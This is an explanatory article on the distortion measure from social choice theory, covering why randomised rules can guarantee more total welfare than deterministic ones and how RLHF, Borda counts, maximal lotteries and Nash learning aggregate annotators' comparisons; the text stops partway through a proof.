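# Randomised AI behaviour as a way to reduce distortion when aggregating people's preferences

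## What is distortion, and why does an AI system that serves many people face it?

Distortion measures how much total benefit a group can lose because its members report only which options they prefer and not how strongly. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 3 means the chosen option may deliver only a third of the benefit of the best option. Researchers who study voting rules devised the measure for elections among software agents, extended it to human voters, and more recently applied it to AI systems, which companies train on large numbers of human judgements. Rules that choose by lottery have lower worst-case distortion than rules that always make the same choice from the same reports, so an AI system might serve its users better, on average, if it randomised some of its behaviour.

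A company faces this problem when it decides how a model should answer a question on which users disagree. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of a series of prompts for which the ideal answer might be subjective. One prompt, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants also rated criteria for answers, such as giving arguments on both sides so that the user could decide, or taking a clear, one-sided stance. No single response can do both. A company can let users adjust the model, and OpenAI says it invests in that, but the model still needs a default for users who adjust nothing, and OpenAI concedes that on some matters "no single default will satisfy everyone".

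### From rankings to a choice

Each possible way of answering is an option, and m is the number of options. A person's utility for an option is a number measuring how much good they would get from it, and the option's social welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities for it. If the company knew these utilities, it could adopt the option with the highest social welfare. But it has only ordinal reports, meaning rankings or judgments about which of two responses is better. These show the order of a person's preferences but not their strength.

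The company could ask people for the numbers directly. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual reasons not to: people find it hard to work out a utility for an option and harder to state it precisely, but most can easily say which of two options they prefer. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) points out that people may not even know their own utilities. Hitzig and colleagues did try to record strength of preference by asking participants to rate each criterion from −10 to 10, with the size of the number showing how much they cared. But to produce a single crowd ranking of responses, the researchers averaged each response's position in people's rankings, so a first place counted the same whether the person who gave it cared a great deal or hardly at all.

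A rule turns reports into a choice. A deterministic rule always selects the same option from the same reports. A randomised rule turns the reports into a lottery, that is, a set of probabilities over the options, and then draws one option from it. For a rule f and a set of reports R, the distortion is

dist(f, R) = sup over all u consistent with R of: [ max over x of SW(x, u) ] ÷ E[ SW(f(R), u) ]

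Here u stands for everyone's utilities, SW(x, u) for the social welfare of option x under those utilities, and E for the expected value over the draw. The formula also covers deterministic rules, which amount to lotteries that give one option probability 1. "Sup" means the largest value that the ratio takes or approaches across all utilities u that could have produced the reports. The rule's distortion is the largest such value over all possible reports. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) states this as a guarantee that a rule with distortion α secures at least 1/α of the best achievable welfare, whatever the hidden utilities are. Because the guarantee describes the worst case, a rule with distortion 3 may still pick the best option on most questions.

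Anshelevich and colleagues give an example with two options, which fits the basic-income question. Let a be a balanced survey of the arguments and b a clear verdict. Of 100 people, 50 prefer a and 50 prefer b. The reports are perfectly even, so a deterministic rule has to break the tie somehow; say it selects a. The following utilities are consistent with the reports:

| | Utility for a | Utility for b |
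|---|---|---|
| Each of the 50 who prefer a | 1/2 (a hair more) | 1/2 (a hair less) |
| Each of the 50 who prefer b | 0 | 1 |
| Social welfare | 25 | 75 |

With n people instead of 100, a yields n/4 and b yields n/4 + n/2 = 3n/4, so choosing a gives the group a third of what b would have given it.

Selecting b would not have been safer. Swap the labels in the table, and the utilities still fit the same 50–50 split, but now a is worth 75 and b is worth 25. Nothing in the reports reveals which side cares more, so no better way of counting them would help. Nor can things get worse than 3 here. Each person's two utilities add up to 1, so those who prefer the selected option have at least 1/2 for it, which puts its social welfare at n/4 or more and leaves at most 3n/4 for the other. (A fair coin toss between a and b brings the worst-case ratio down to 3/2.)

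The fixed choice becomes riskier as the number of options grows. Boutilier and colleagues keep the even split between a and b as first choices but allow m options in all. Suppose people who rank a first have utility 1/m for every option, while people who rank b first have utility 1 for b and 0 for the rest. The total utility of a is then n/2 × 1/m, and the total for b is n/2 higher, which makes it m + 1 times as large. With four candidate responses, as in OpenAI's study, choosing a would give one-fifth of the total utility of choosing b.

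### Putting people's utilities on one scale

The table gave every person exactly one unit of utility to spread over the options, which is called the unit-sum assumption. Without some such limit, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion, and the measure is of little use to a company. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) gives a two-option example in which the winner's social welfare is 100 times lower than the loser's, and if utilities can be of any size, that factor could be a million.

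Choosing by lottery does not eliminate distortion either. Boutilier and colleagues consider rankings in which each of the m options is somebody's first choice. Any lottery must give at least one of these options a probability of 1/m or less. If one person who ranks that option first values it very highly, and all other utilities are tiny, the expected welfare is only about 1/m of the best achievable.

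*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons researchers give for normalising utilities, which means putting everyone on a common scale. Normalising stops the result from depending on the units used for each person's utility. It also gives each person an equal say, much as in one person, one vote. Boutilier and colleagues note that without it, someone with utility 1 for option a and 0 for everything else would have twice the influence of someone with utility 1/2 for option b and 0 for everything else. Where people report utilities directly, normalising removes the reward for exaggeration. It also makes it possible to prove reasonable bounds, which Aziz describes as "a trick of the trade".

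The argument from equal say is the most persuasive of these, but unit-sum utilities don't capture how much is at stake for each person. They do capture indifference, since a person who does not care puts 1/m on every option and so favours none of them. But two people with equally lopsided preferences both put 1 on their favourite and 0 on the rest, even if one person's livelihood is at stake and the other's preference is a matter of taste. The scale also depends on the list of options. If a fifth response that somebody likes is added, that person's utilities for the other four must shrink, although those responses are no better or worse for them than before.

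Relative utilitarianism instead rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then sums them. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) discusses this rule and the several sets of axioms that economists have offered for it. Work on AI training often assumes only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is a weaker assumption than unit-sum. A separate line of research, the metric setting, replaces utilities with costs and treats each person's cost for an option as a distance in a common space. The geometry of that space limits how far the hidden costs can diverge from the reported rankings.

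Whatever the scale, adding up people's utilities makes sense only if a unit of one person's utility is comparable with a unit of another's. Boutilier and colleagues assume that people have numerical utilities, that these can be compared across people, and that the aim is to maximise their sum, and they acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds in every setting. The standard theory of utility, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, derives a person's utilities from their choices among gambles. It offers little basis for comparing one person's utilities with another's, and economists have objected to such comparisons at least since Lionel Robbins in the 1930s. Boutilier and colleagues reply that the assumptions hold approximately in recommender systems, online commerce and similar applications. That seems fair for a system that recommends films, but it is less obvious for a model that handles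 questions about religion or sexuality, where people disagree partly about whose interests should count and for how much.

Aziz offers a guarantee that avoids comparing utilities across people. Suppose a rule secures a share α of the best welfare under normalised utilities. Then, however each person's utilities are rescaled, no other achievable outcome would leave everyone at least as well off, and someone better off, after all its utilities were multiplied by α. For α = 1/3, no alternative could make everyone at least three times as well off and someone more than three times as well off. The result is correct, but it rules out almost nothing on contested questions. If even one person ranks the selected option first and gets any good from it, no alternative can triple that person's utility, so the condition holds automatically. The 25-against-75 choice in the table passes this test, and anyone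 who thinks it a bad choice is already comparing utilities across people.

The third assumption, that the aim is to maximise the sum of people's utilities, leaves out how the benefit is spread. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both responses give the same social welfare, so distortion does not distinguish them, even though many people would prefer the even split.

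### From software agents to language models

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced distortion in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, which studied votes among autonomous software agents. Unlike humans, these agents usually assign each candidate an exact utility. An election that takes only rankings discards these utilities, and distortion measures the resulting loss of social welfare. Procaccia and Rosenschein studied deterministic rules. Boutilier and colleagues later applied the concept to people, whose utilities are hidden, and focused on randomised rules. A large literature followed, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) calls distortion a central measure of efficiency loss in social choice.

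Distortion reached AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for fitting language models to human wishes. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Where they rank several responses, developers often convert the ranking into pairs. Developers then train a reward model, a program that scores responses, to predict the annotators' choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is the person's utility for a response. If the two utilities are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either response, and as the gap widens, the person becomes nearly certain to pick the one with higher utility. The number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty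 for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The procedure fits one score per response to the judgements of many annotators. If the annotators all wanted the same thing and merely made mistakes, this would average out their errors. When they really disagree, the same calculation determines whose preference prevails, and Halpern and colleagues conclude that reward modelling is then a form of preference aggregation. Developers may think they are estimating quality, but they are in effect holding an election. Under idealised conditions, the voting rule is the Borda count, which dates from the eighteenth century. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as a utility function for a "mythical" representative user, and ask whether serving that user well also serves the real ones.

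Under the Bradley–Terry model, a nearly indifferent person's answers vary while a person with a strong preference answers consistently, so repeating the same comparison many times with the same person would reveal how strong their preference is. But each annotator typically judges only a small number of pairs. Halpern and colleagues observe that, with a single comparison per person, a 50–50 result could come from a population in which nobody cares or from one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. As in the two-option example, the information about preference strength is missing.

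In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) proposed distortion as a way to evaluate RLHF, but warned that the definition does not transfer directly. Voters typically rank every candidate on a fixed list, whereas a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses and each annotator sees only a handful. A year later, Gölz and colleagues made the idea precise by fixing a single prompt and a finite set of responses. They compare the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach with the average utility of the policy that training produces. They believe theirs is the first systematic analysis of its kind. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) further connects alignment to voting theory, with a proof that alignment is an instance of a known type of social choice problem whenever people's utilities are linear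 in the features of a response.

Distortion matters little where people agree. OpenAI found that about 80% of the time, its participants' rankings matched those that a model derived from the company's written rules for model behaviour. The mismatches were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with the company's rules, and agreement among the participants may be lower, but the results suggest that distortion is mainly a problem for particular kinds of request.

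Those requests raise two separate questions. The first is how much a lottery helps when the reports are noisy comparisons from real annotators and the model must stay close to its starting point, which can be studied with proofs and measurements. The second is whether an AI system may use a lottery at all, which is a moral and political question. Someone who asks about basic income and draws the answer they like less can fairly object that another person, asking the same thing a minute later, got the answer they wanted. A better expected total does not by itself meet that objection.

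## Why can a lottery guarantee more welfare than any fixed choice?

In the two-option example, 50 people prefer a balanced survey, a, and 50 prefer a clear verdict, b. Each person's two utilities add up to 1, so choosing by a fair coin flip gives each person an expected utility of exactly 1/2, whatever the two hidden utilities are. For n people, the expected social welfare is therefore n/2. The better option gives at most 3n/4, so the worst ratio of its welfare to the lottery's is (3n/4) ÷ (n/2) = 1.5, compared with 3 for either fixed choice.

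A fair coin works well only when the votes are evenly split. If all 100 people prefer a and put their whole unit of utility on it, the coin achieves only half the possible welfare, so the ratio of the best option's welfare to the lottery's is 2. The odds should therefore depend on the votes. Suppose a rule picks each option with probability equal to its vote share. If a share p prefers a and cares only about a, while everyone else very slightly prefers b, then a is worth (1 + p)/2 per person and the lottery is worth p² + (1 − p)/2. The ratio peaks at about 1.52, when p is about 0.41. Choosing the odds more carefully lowers the worst case to 1.5, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) shows that no rule for two options can do better.

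### Why one bad case cannot defeat every option

We can treat distortion as a game against an imaginary adversary who picks utilities that fit the reports and make the ratio as large as possible. If the rule always selects a, the adversary only needs utilities under which a does badly. If the rule tosses a coin, the adversary knows the odds but must choose the utilities before the coin lands. Each person's utilities sum to one, so any utility the adversary takes from a must go to b, which the coin selects half the time.

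| Social welfare for 100 people | If supporters of b care more | If supporters of a care more |
|---|---|---|
| Always select a | 25 | 75 |
| Always select b | 75 | 25 |
| Toss a fair coin (expected) | 50 | 50 |

If the table's two columns are equally likely, the coin does no better on average than always selecting option a, since both average 50. But the coin gives an expected welfare of 50 in either column, while a fixed choice gives only 25 in one of them. With the coin, the group will actually get 25 or 75, depending on the toss. All the guarantees in this section are for expected welfare, averaged over the random choice.

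Ebadian and colleagues also work through a less symmetrical case, in which three people rank the options in the orders a-b-c, a-c-b and b-a-c. The sensible-looking choice, a, can provide much less welfare than b. If a's two supporters value every option at 1/3 and b's supporter puts all their value on b, then a is worth 2/3 in total and b is worth 5/3, or 2.5 times as much.

The best lottery here selects a with probability 0.59, b with probability 0.41 and c never. Under the same utilities, the ratio falls to about 1.545. The adversary could instead make a the best option by having a's supporters assign all their utility to a while b's supporter is indifferent, but that ratio is also about 1.545. Raising a's probability would increase the ratio when b is best, and lowering it would increase the ratio when a is best, so the best lottery makes the two ratios equal.

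### How badly a fixed choice can do

The gap between fixed choices and lotteries widens as the number of options grows. Researchers usually describe it by order of growth: a distortion of order m² stays between two constant multiples of m² as m increases. Anshelevich and colleagues give a set of rankings on which every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least this order. With 100 options and 9,800 people, it looks like this:

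- Each of 98 options is the first choice of 100 people.
- Nobody ranks either of the other two options, y and z, first. Half the people rank y second and half rank z second, and people who share a first choice also share a second choice.

Suppose the rule selects y or z. Everyone may have put their whole unit of utility on their first choice, in which case the selected option is worth nothing and the distortion is unbounded. A rule can avoid this only by selecting one of the 98 first choices. Call it x, and suppose its supporters rank y second (if they rank z second, swap the two labels). These utilities fit the rankings:

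- The 100 supporters of x are indifferent and have 1/100 for every option.
- The other 4,800 people who rank y second put everything on their first choice.
- The 4,900 people who rank z second have 1/2 for their first choice and 1/2 for z.

The total utility of x is 100 × 1/100 = 1. For z it is 4,900 × 1/2 = 2,450, plus 1 from the supporters of x, so the rule achieves only 1/2,451 of the best achievable welfare. With m options, the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare from x is m(m − 2)/4 + 1. This ratio grows with the square of m because the supporters of x are only one group among m − 2, and each of them may get only 1/m from x.

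Plurality, the rule that selects the option with the most first places, has a distortion of at most m². Its winner is the first choice of at least n/m people, since n first places are spread over m options. Each of these people values their first choice at 1/m or more, so the winner is worth at least n/m² in total. No option can be worth more than n, so the best option is worth at most m² times as much as the winner.

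*Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact formula for the distortion of any fixed choice c on any set of rankings. Each rival option x gets a score, which is the sum of 1/k over the people who prefer x to c, where k is the position in which each person ranks x. The distortion is 1 + mS/p, where m is the number of options, S is the highest rival's score and p is the number of people who rank c first. For the worst rankings for plurality, this gives 1 + m²/2, or 5,001 at m = 100.

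First places are the only thing in the formula that protects a fixed choice. If everybody ranks an option second, they may all have zero utility for it. This is why the Borda count, which can select an option that nobody ranks first, has unbounded distortion, as Procaccia and Rosenschein showed. (That result assumes that people report exact rankings. The noisy comparisons used in AI training lead to different figures.)

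A company that ignored everyone's reports and picked one of the 100 options at random would have a better guarantee than any of these rules. Each of the n people has one unit of utility spread over m options, so a uniform draw gives each person 1/m in expectation, or n/m in total. No option is worth more than n, so the distortion is at most m, which is 100 here. Any deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 2,451. A uniform draw is still a poor way to decide, because it ignores what people want. If everyone puts their whole unit on the same option, plurality selects that option, while a uniform draw picks a different one 99 times in 100. A useful lottery has to follow the rankings while keeping some of the uniform draw's guarantee.

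### The harmonic rule

Boutilier and colleagues proposed a simple rule of this kind. Each person gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third, and so on down to 1/m for their last. The points for option x add up to its harmonic score, h(x). The rule then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws an option uniformly at random, and on tails it draws one with probability proportional to its harmonic score. Each person hands out H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points, so the probability of selecting x is

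P(x) = 1/(2m) + h(x)/(2nH)

To find the rule's distortion, we first bound an option's social welfare. A person who ranks an option in position k has a utility of at most 1/k for it, because they value the k − 1 options above it at least as much and their utilities add up to 1. Summing these bounds over everyone shows that an option's social welfare is at most its harmonic score. Let z be the best option, and let t be a threshold for its score.

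- **The score of z is at least t.** The rule selects z with probability at least t/(2nH). Its expected welfare is at least that fraction of the welfare of z, so the ratio is at most 2nH/t.
- **The score of z is below t.** The welfare of z is then below t too. The uniform draw happens half the time and is worth n/m, so the expected welfare is at least n/(2m), and the ratio is at most 2mt/n.

Raising the threshold t lowers the bound that applies when z scores well and raises the one that applies when z scores badly. The two bounds are equal at t = n√(H/m), where both are 2√(mH). Because H grows like the logarithm of m, the distortion is at most of order √(m log m). At m = 100, H is about 5.19, so the distortion is at most about 46.

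If an option is worth a great deal in total, many people must rank it high, so the harmonic half of the rule gives it a decent chance of being chosen. If the best option has a low score, it can't be worth very much, and the uniform half alone captures a reasonable share of its value. In the example with 9,800 people, the harmonic rule's expected welfare is at least 115 under the utilities that made the fixed choice worth 1.

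The harmonic rule is also strategyproof, meaning that nobody can raise their own expected utility by reporting a false ranking. Bhaskar and colleagues proved in 2018 that every strategyproof rule has a distortion of at least order √(m log m), so no strategyproof rule can have a distortion lower than the harmonic rule's by more than a constant factor.

### A limit on every lottery

Boutilier and colleagues also proved that no rule can have a distortion below order √m. Their proof uses more groups of people than a lottery can serve well. For example, 1,000 people choosing among 100 options might form ten groups of 100, each with a different first choice. The probabilities of these ten favourites add up to at most 1, so at least one favourite has a probability of 1/10 or less.

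The adversary, who can see the lottery, has that group's 100 members place all their utility on their favourite option, while the other 900 people assign 1/100 to every option. The group's favourite then has welfare 100 + 9 = 109, and every other option has welfare 9. The lottery picks the group's favourite with probability at most 0.1, so the lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19. The best option's welfare is therefore at least 5.7 times the lottery's.

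For general m, the construction uses √m groups. The neglected favourite is worth at least n/√m but is chosen with probability at most 1/√m, and every other option is worth less than n/m, so the ratio is at least √m/2. Boutilier and colleagues stated the bound as √m/3, but Ebadian and colleagues point out that the original argument gives √m/2.

No lottery can beat this limit, because the rankings don't show which of the ten groups cares. More randomness would not help either. A uniform draw over all 100 options gives each favourite a probability of only 1/100, which raises the ratio to 10.9.

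### The stable lottery rule

In 2012, Boutilier and colleagues gave an intricate rule with a distortion of at most order √m × log\* m, where log\* m is the number of times one has to take the logarithm of m before the result is 1 or less. This left a small gap above the lower bound of order √m, since log\* m is at most 5 for any number of options that could arise in practice. Ebadian and colleagues later closed the gap with a rule that attains order √m, using an idea from committee elections.

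Suppose n people rank a set of options, and a committee is any k of those options. A committee is stable if, for every option outside it, fewer than n/k people prefer that option to every member of the committee. The idea is that n/k people deserve one of the k seats, so a committee leaves them out if they all prefer the same outside option to every member. For some sets of rankings, no committee of a given size is stable. But Cheng and colleagues proved in 2020 that a stable lottery over committees always exists. In a stable lottery, the average number of people who prefer any given option to every member of the chosen committee is below n/k.

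The proof treats choosing a committee as a game against an opponent, who names a challenger option and wants many people to prefer it to every committee member. The minimax theorem for two-player games implies that when both players may randomise, it makes no difference who announces their lottery first, so we can assume the opponent does. The committee can then be k independent draws from the opponent's lottery. Since the challenger and the k members are all drawn from the same lottery, the chance that the challenger is any given person's strict favourite is at most 1/(k + 1). Over n people, the average number who prefer the challenger to every member is therefore at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k.

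To choose among m options, the stable lottery rule uses committees of size √m, so with 100 options each committee has ten members. With probability 1/2, the rule draws a committee from a stable lottery and then selects one of its members at random. Otherwise, it draws uniformly from all m options.

1. Let z be the best option. Anyone who does not prefer z to the whole committee gets at least as much utility from some member as from z. Each of the others gets at most 1 from z, because no utility exceeds 1. The ten members' social welfare therefore adds up to at least the welfare of z, minus 1 for every person who prefers z to all of them.
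2. Stability means that, on average, fewer than n/10 people do. The members' combined welfare is on average at least the welfare of z minus n/10.
3. A member picked at random has a tenth of the combined welfare, so the committee draw is worth at least a tenth of the welfare of z, minus n/100.
4. The uniform draw is worth n/100, which makes up the shortfall. The two draws together are worth at least a tenth of the welfare of z.
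5. The rule uses each draw half the time, so its expected welfare is at least a twentieth of the welfare of z.

The distortion is at most 2√m with m options, or 20 with 100 options. This is within a factor of four of the limit that no lottery can beat.

A rule whose only aim is high total welfare therefore ends up representing large groups. If the lottery gave little probability to anything that a large group ranks highly, that group might be the one with strong feelings while everyone else is nearly indifferent, and most of the achievable welfare would be lost. The rankings don't reveal which large groups feel strongly, so the lottery can only protect against this loss by giving some probability to options that each of them ranks highly. Small groups matter less to the total. A group of fewer than n/10 people can only lose a total of less than n/10 units of utility, and step 4 shows that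 the uniform draw covers that loss. Ebadian and colleagues write that for a rule that aims to be efficient "it pays to also be fair", but representing groups for the sake of the total is a weaker commitment than proportional fairness, which they study separately.

The proof of the stable lottery rule's bound doesn't need the full unit-sum assumption, only that each utility is at most 1 and each person's utilities add up to at least 1. The bound therefore also holds when everyone's favourite option has utility 1, or when people approve of some options (utility 1) and not others (utility 0). The harmonic rule's guarantee is weaker under either of these assumptions, with distortion growing slightly faster than m^(2/3). But the stable lottery rule isn't strategyproof, because its distortion is lower than any strategyproof rule can achieve when m is large. A company that expects users to misreport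 their preferences strategically may prefer the harmonic rule despite its weaker guarantee.

### Constants, small numbers of options and absolute losses

The order of growth leaves out constant factors, which can matter more than the order itself. Ebadian and colleagues note that the stable lottery rule would still have a distortion of order √m if the uniform draw had any other fixed share of the probability, even 0.0001 instead of 1/2. But with a share of 0.0001, the argument above limits the distortion only to 10,000 × √m. With 100 options, that bound is 100,000, far worse than the 100 for a purely uniform draw.

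The formulas are also of little use when there are only a few options, as there usually are when a company compares candidate responses. With four options, the lower limit √m/2 equals 1, and every rule has a distortion of at least 1 anyway. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, therefore calculated the distortion of scoring rules numerically. These rules give each option points for its position in every ranking. The deterministic version selects the option with the most points, and the randomised version draws an option with probability proportional to its points.

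| Number of options | Best deterministic scoring rule | Best randomised scoring rule | Lower limit for any lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

With four responses, as in OpenAI's study, the best randomised scoring rule guarantees about 46% of the best achievable welfare, and the best deterministic one guarantees 12%. The deterministic figure comes from a search over a fine grid of scoring rules, and a deterministic rule of another type might do better. But no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 20%, less than half of what the lottery guarantees, because the even split between two first choices described in the previous section gives every such rule a distortion of at least m + 1, which is 5 with four responses.

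In these calculations, which lottery looks best also depends on the number of options. For large m, the best scoring rule for a lottery adds the same extra points to every position, much as the uniform draw does in the harmonic rule. With four options, that rule has a distortion of 2.75, while drawing in proportion to harmonic scores alone gives 2.35. The uniform element protects against bad cases that mostly arise when there are many options, so with few options it raises distortion overall.

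The harmonic rule's uniform draw can make it pass over an option that everyone prefers. If everyone ranks the same one of four options first, the rule selects that option with a probability of only 1/8 + 1/(2 × 2.08), or about 0.37. Few people would accept an AI system that chose its users' unanimous favourite so rarely. A company can avoid this by computing the best lottery for the rankings it has actually received. Boutilier and colleagues showed how to do this with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. When everyone has the same first choice, the computed lottery always selects it. For any other rankings, it has the lowest distortion that those rankings allow, so its distortion is never higher than that of the stable lottery rule.

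*Computational Aspects of Distortion* gives a much smaller version of the program, based on a proof that the worst case for any lottery is one in which each person values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. With 1,000 people and 60 options, the new program finished in under 150 seconds on every test. On all but one type of simulated ranking, the earlier program had not finished after three hours.

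The lottery's advantage looks much larger when the loss is measured as a ratio than as a difference. In the example with 9,800 people, the fixed choice has a total utility of 1, the best option has 2,451, and the harmonic rule has an expected total of at least 115. The ratio of the best option's utility to the utility achieved therefore falls from 2,451 under the fixed choice to 21 or less under the harmonic rule. But the fixed choice falls short of the best option by 0.25 units of utility per person, and the harmonic rule still falls short by more than 0.23, because it rarely selects z.

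Caragiannis and colleagues study this difference as regret, which is the best achievable welfare minus the expected welfare of the rule, divided by the number of people. The best deterministic rule has a worst-case regret of 1/2, and they prove that no lottery can guarantee less than 1/4. By this measure a lottery can at most halve the loss, as the coin does in the two-option case. Their best guarantee for a lottery with many options is (1 − 1/m²)/2, which at m = 100 is 0.49995, hardly an improvement on the fixed choice. The very large ratios arise when the selected option is worth almost nothing, so a lottery can provide a hundred times as much welfare and still give people little. With two or three options the difference is more substantial, since even in the worst case the lottery delivers well over half of what the best option would.

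## How much would an AI system trained on human comparisons gain?

When people give exact rankings and each person's utilities sum to one, a deterministic rule for choosing among m options can lose a factor of order m² in total utility, while the best lottery loses a factor of order √m at worst. Annotators' comparisons are noisier, and the noise reduces the loss from deterministic rules much more than the loss from lotteries. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which developers usually assume, the best lottery improves on common deterministic rules by a factor of at most about two when there are many options.

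### What inconsistent answers reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who are nearly indifferent give inconsistent answers, so their votes tend to cancel out. In the basic-income example, exact reports produced a tie between the survey and the verdict, even though half the people cared a great deal and the other half hardly at all. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utilities. If β is 5, the indifferent half split evenly, while the others pick the verdict 99.3% of the time. The verdict then wins about 75% of comparisons, so counting votes leads to the better choice.

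Gölz and colleagues let utilities range from 0 to 1, so β determines how reliably someone picks the response they prefer when the utility gap between two responses is as large as possible. They pick it with probability 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 5.

This probability rises most steeply where the two utilities are equal and levels off as the gap between them widens. With β at 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the probability from 50% to 62%, while a gap ten times as large raises it only to 99.3%. Weak preferences therefore still count for more than they should. If the probability rose in a straight line with the gap, a company could calculate the differences in average utility exactly from the share of comparisons each response wins, and pick the best response every time.

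Gölz and colleagues use this to prove a limit that applies to every rule, including lotteries. A version of their example with β = 5 goes as follows:

- 20% of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others.
- 80% of people have utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others.

The special response has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other. Yet it wins only about half of its comparisons, because the large group picks it 38% of the time and the small group almost always does. Everyone is indifferent among the other responses, so comparisons between them are also even. After a tiny adjustment to the group sizes, every win rate is exactly one half, so no rule can identify the special response from the comparisons, no matter how many people the company asks. If there are many responses, the rule will almost always select one of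 the others and achieve 40% of the best possible utility.

As the large group's preference gets weaker, and the small group shrinks to keep the votes even, the ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

This is 2.53 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. When each person makes a single comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion. If each person makes several comparisons, a more elaborate rule might identify the special response from which answers came from the same person. The limit then applies only to rules that give a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses to every other one. Most well-regarded voting rules meet this condition.

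All of this depends on annotators being inconsistent when they are indifferent. If an annotator who hardly cares always picks the shorter response, their preference looks as strong as that of someone who cares a lot. The model also assumes the same β for everyone. Doubling one person's β has the same effect on their choices as doubling all their utilities, so a careful annotator looks like one with strong preferences. A company that relied on these guarantees might give extra weight to careful people.

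### Why RLHF resembles a Borda count

RLHF amounts to a Borda count when the developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair, and can give each response whatever score fits best. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that these scores rank responses by Borda score, or average win rate, which is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for a response must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

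The Borda winner may not be the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If a colour scores a win each time a person ranks it above another, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF would therefore favour red, although three of the five people put blue first. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

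Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect because they think an aligned model should return what the majority prefers. But red may be the better choice if the aim is to maximise total utility. The three people who prefer blue might do so only slightly, while the other two strongly prefer red.

Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first take a majority vote among the annotators for each pair of responses, then fit the scores to the results. This changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so a close vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

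### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery comes from a game in which two players each name an option and a randomly chosen person says which they prefer. It is a way of choosing an option at random that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other player names. A maximal lottery always exists, and a developer can compute it from pairwise vote shares alone.

It matters most when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 100 people compare a balanced survey (a), a clear verdict (b) and a short reply asking what the user wants to know (c):

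| Comparison | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60 to 40 | 20 |
| b against c | 55 to 45 | 10 |
| c against a | 65 to 35 | 30 |

If a player always names the same option, another option beats it. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, here 1/6 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/3 for c. An opponent who names c loses to b by 10 votes half the time and beats a by 30 votes a sixth of the time, so the average margin is zero. The average is also zero if the opponent names a or b. If all three margins were equal, each option would have a probability of 1/3.

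When one option beats each of the others in a majority vote, the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1, so an AI system following this rule would behave deterministically. With two options, it would choose at random only if the vote were exactly tied. If 100 people split 51–49, everyone gets the majority's response, and if two people in the majority change their minds, everyone gets the other one.

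How often the system would randomise depends on how often majority preferences form a cycle. If the responses lie on a single scale, such as from cautious to blunt, and everyone prefers responses closer to their own position, the median person's favourite cannot lose a majority vote. If instead a large number of people each ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear about 9% of the time. Real annotators fit neither description, and the distortion guarantees don't depend on how common cycles are, so a company can't use those guarantees to predict how often its system would randomise.

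Adding an option can also create a cycle. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting*, two of three people prefer one option to another, so the second is never selected. Adding a third option creates a cycle, and the second option's probability of selection rises to 1/3. A company that added a new candidate response could therefore end up using an old one that previously had no chance of selection.

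Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a model using such a game. NLHF trains the model, without fitting scores, so that people would prefer its responses to those of any other permitted policy at least half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF approximates a maximal lottery when the model is free to move away from its starting point.

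### A gain of at most about two

Maximal lotteries match the Bradley–Terry limit exactly, so with many options and one comparison per person, no rule has a better guarantee. The proof by Gölz and colleagues is short. For any two options x and y, with average utilities U(x) and U(y), they show that

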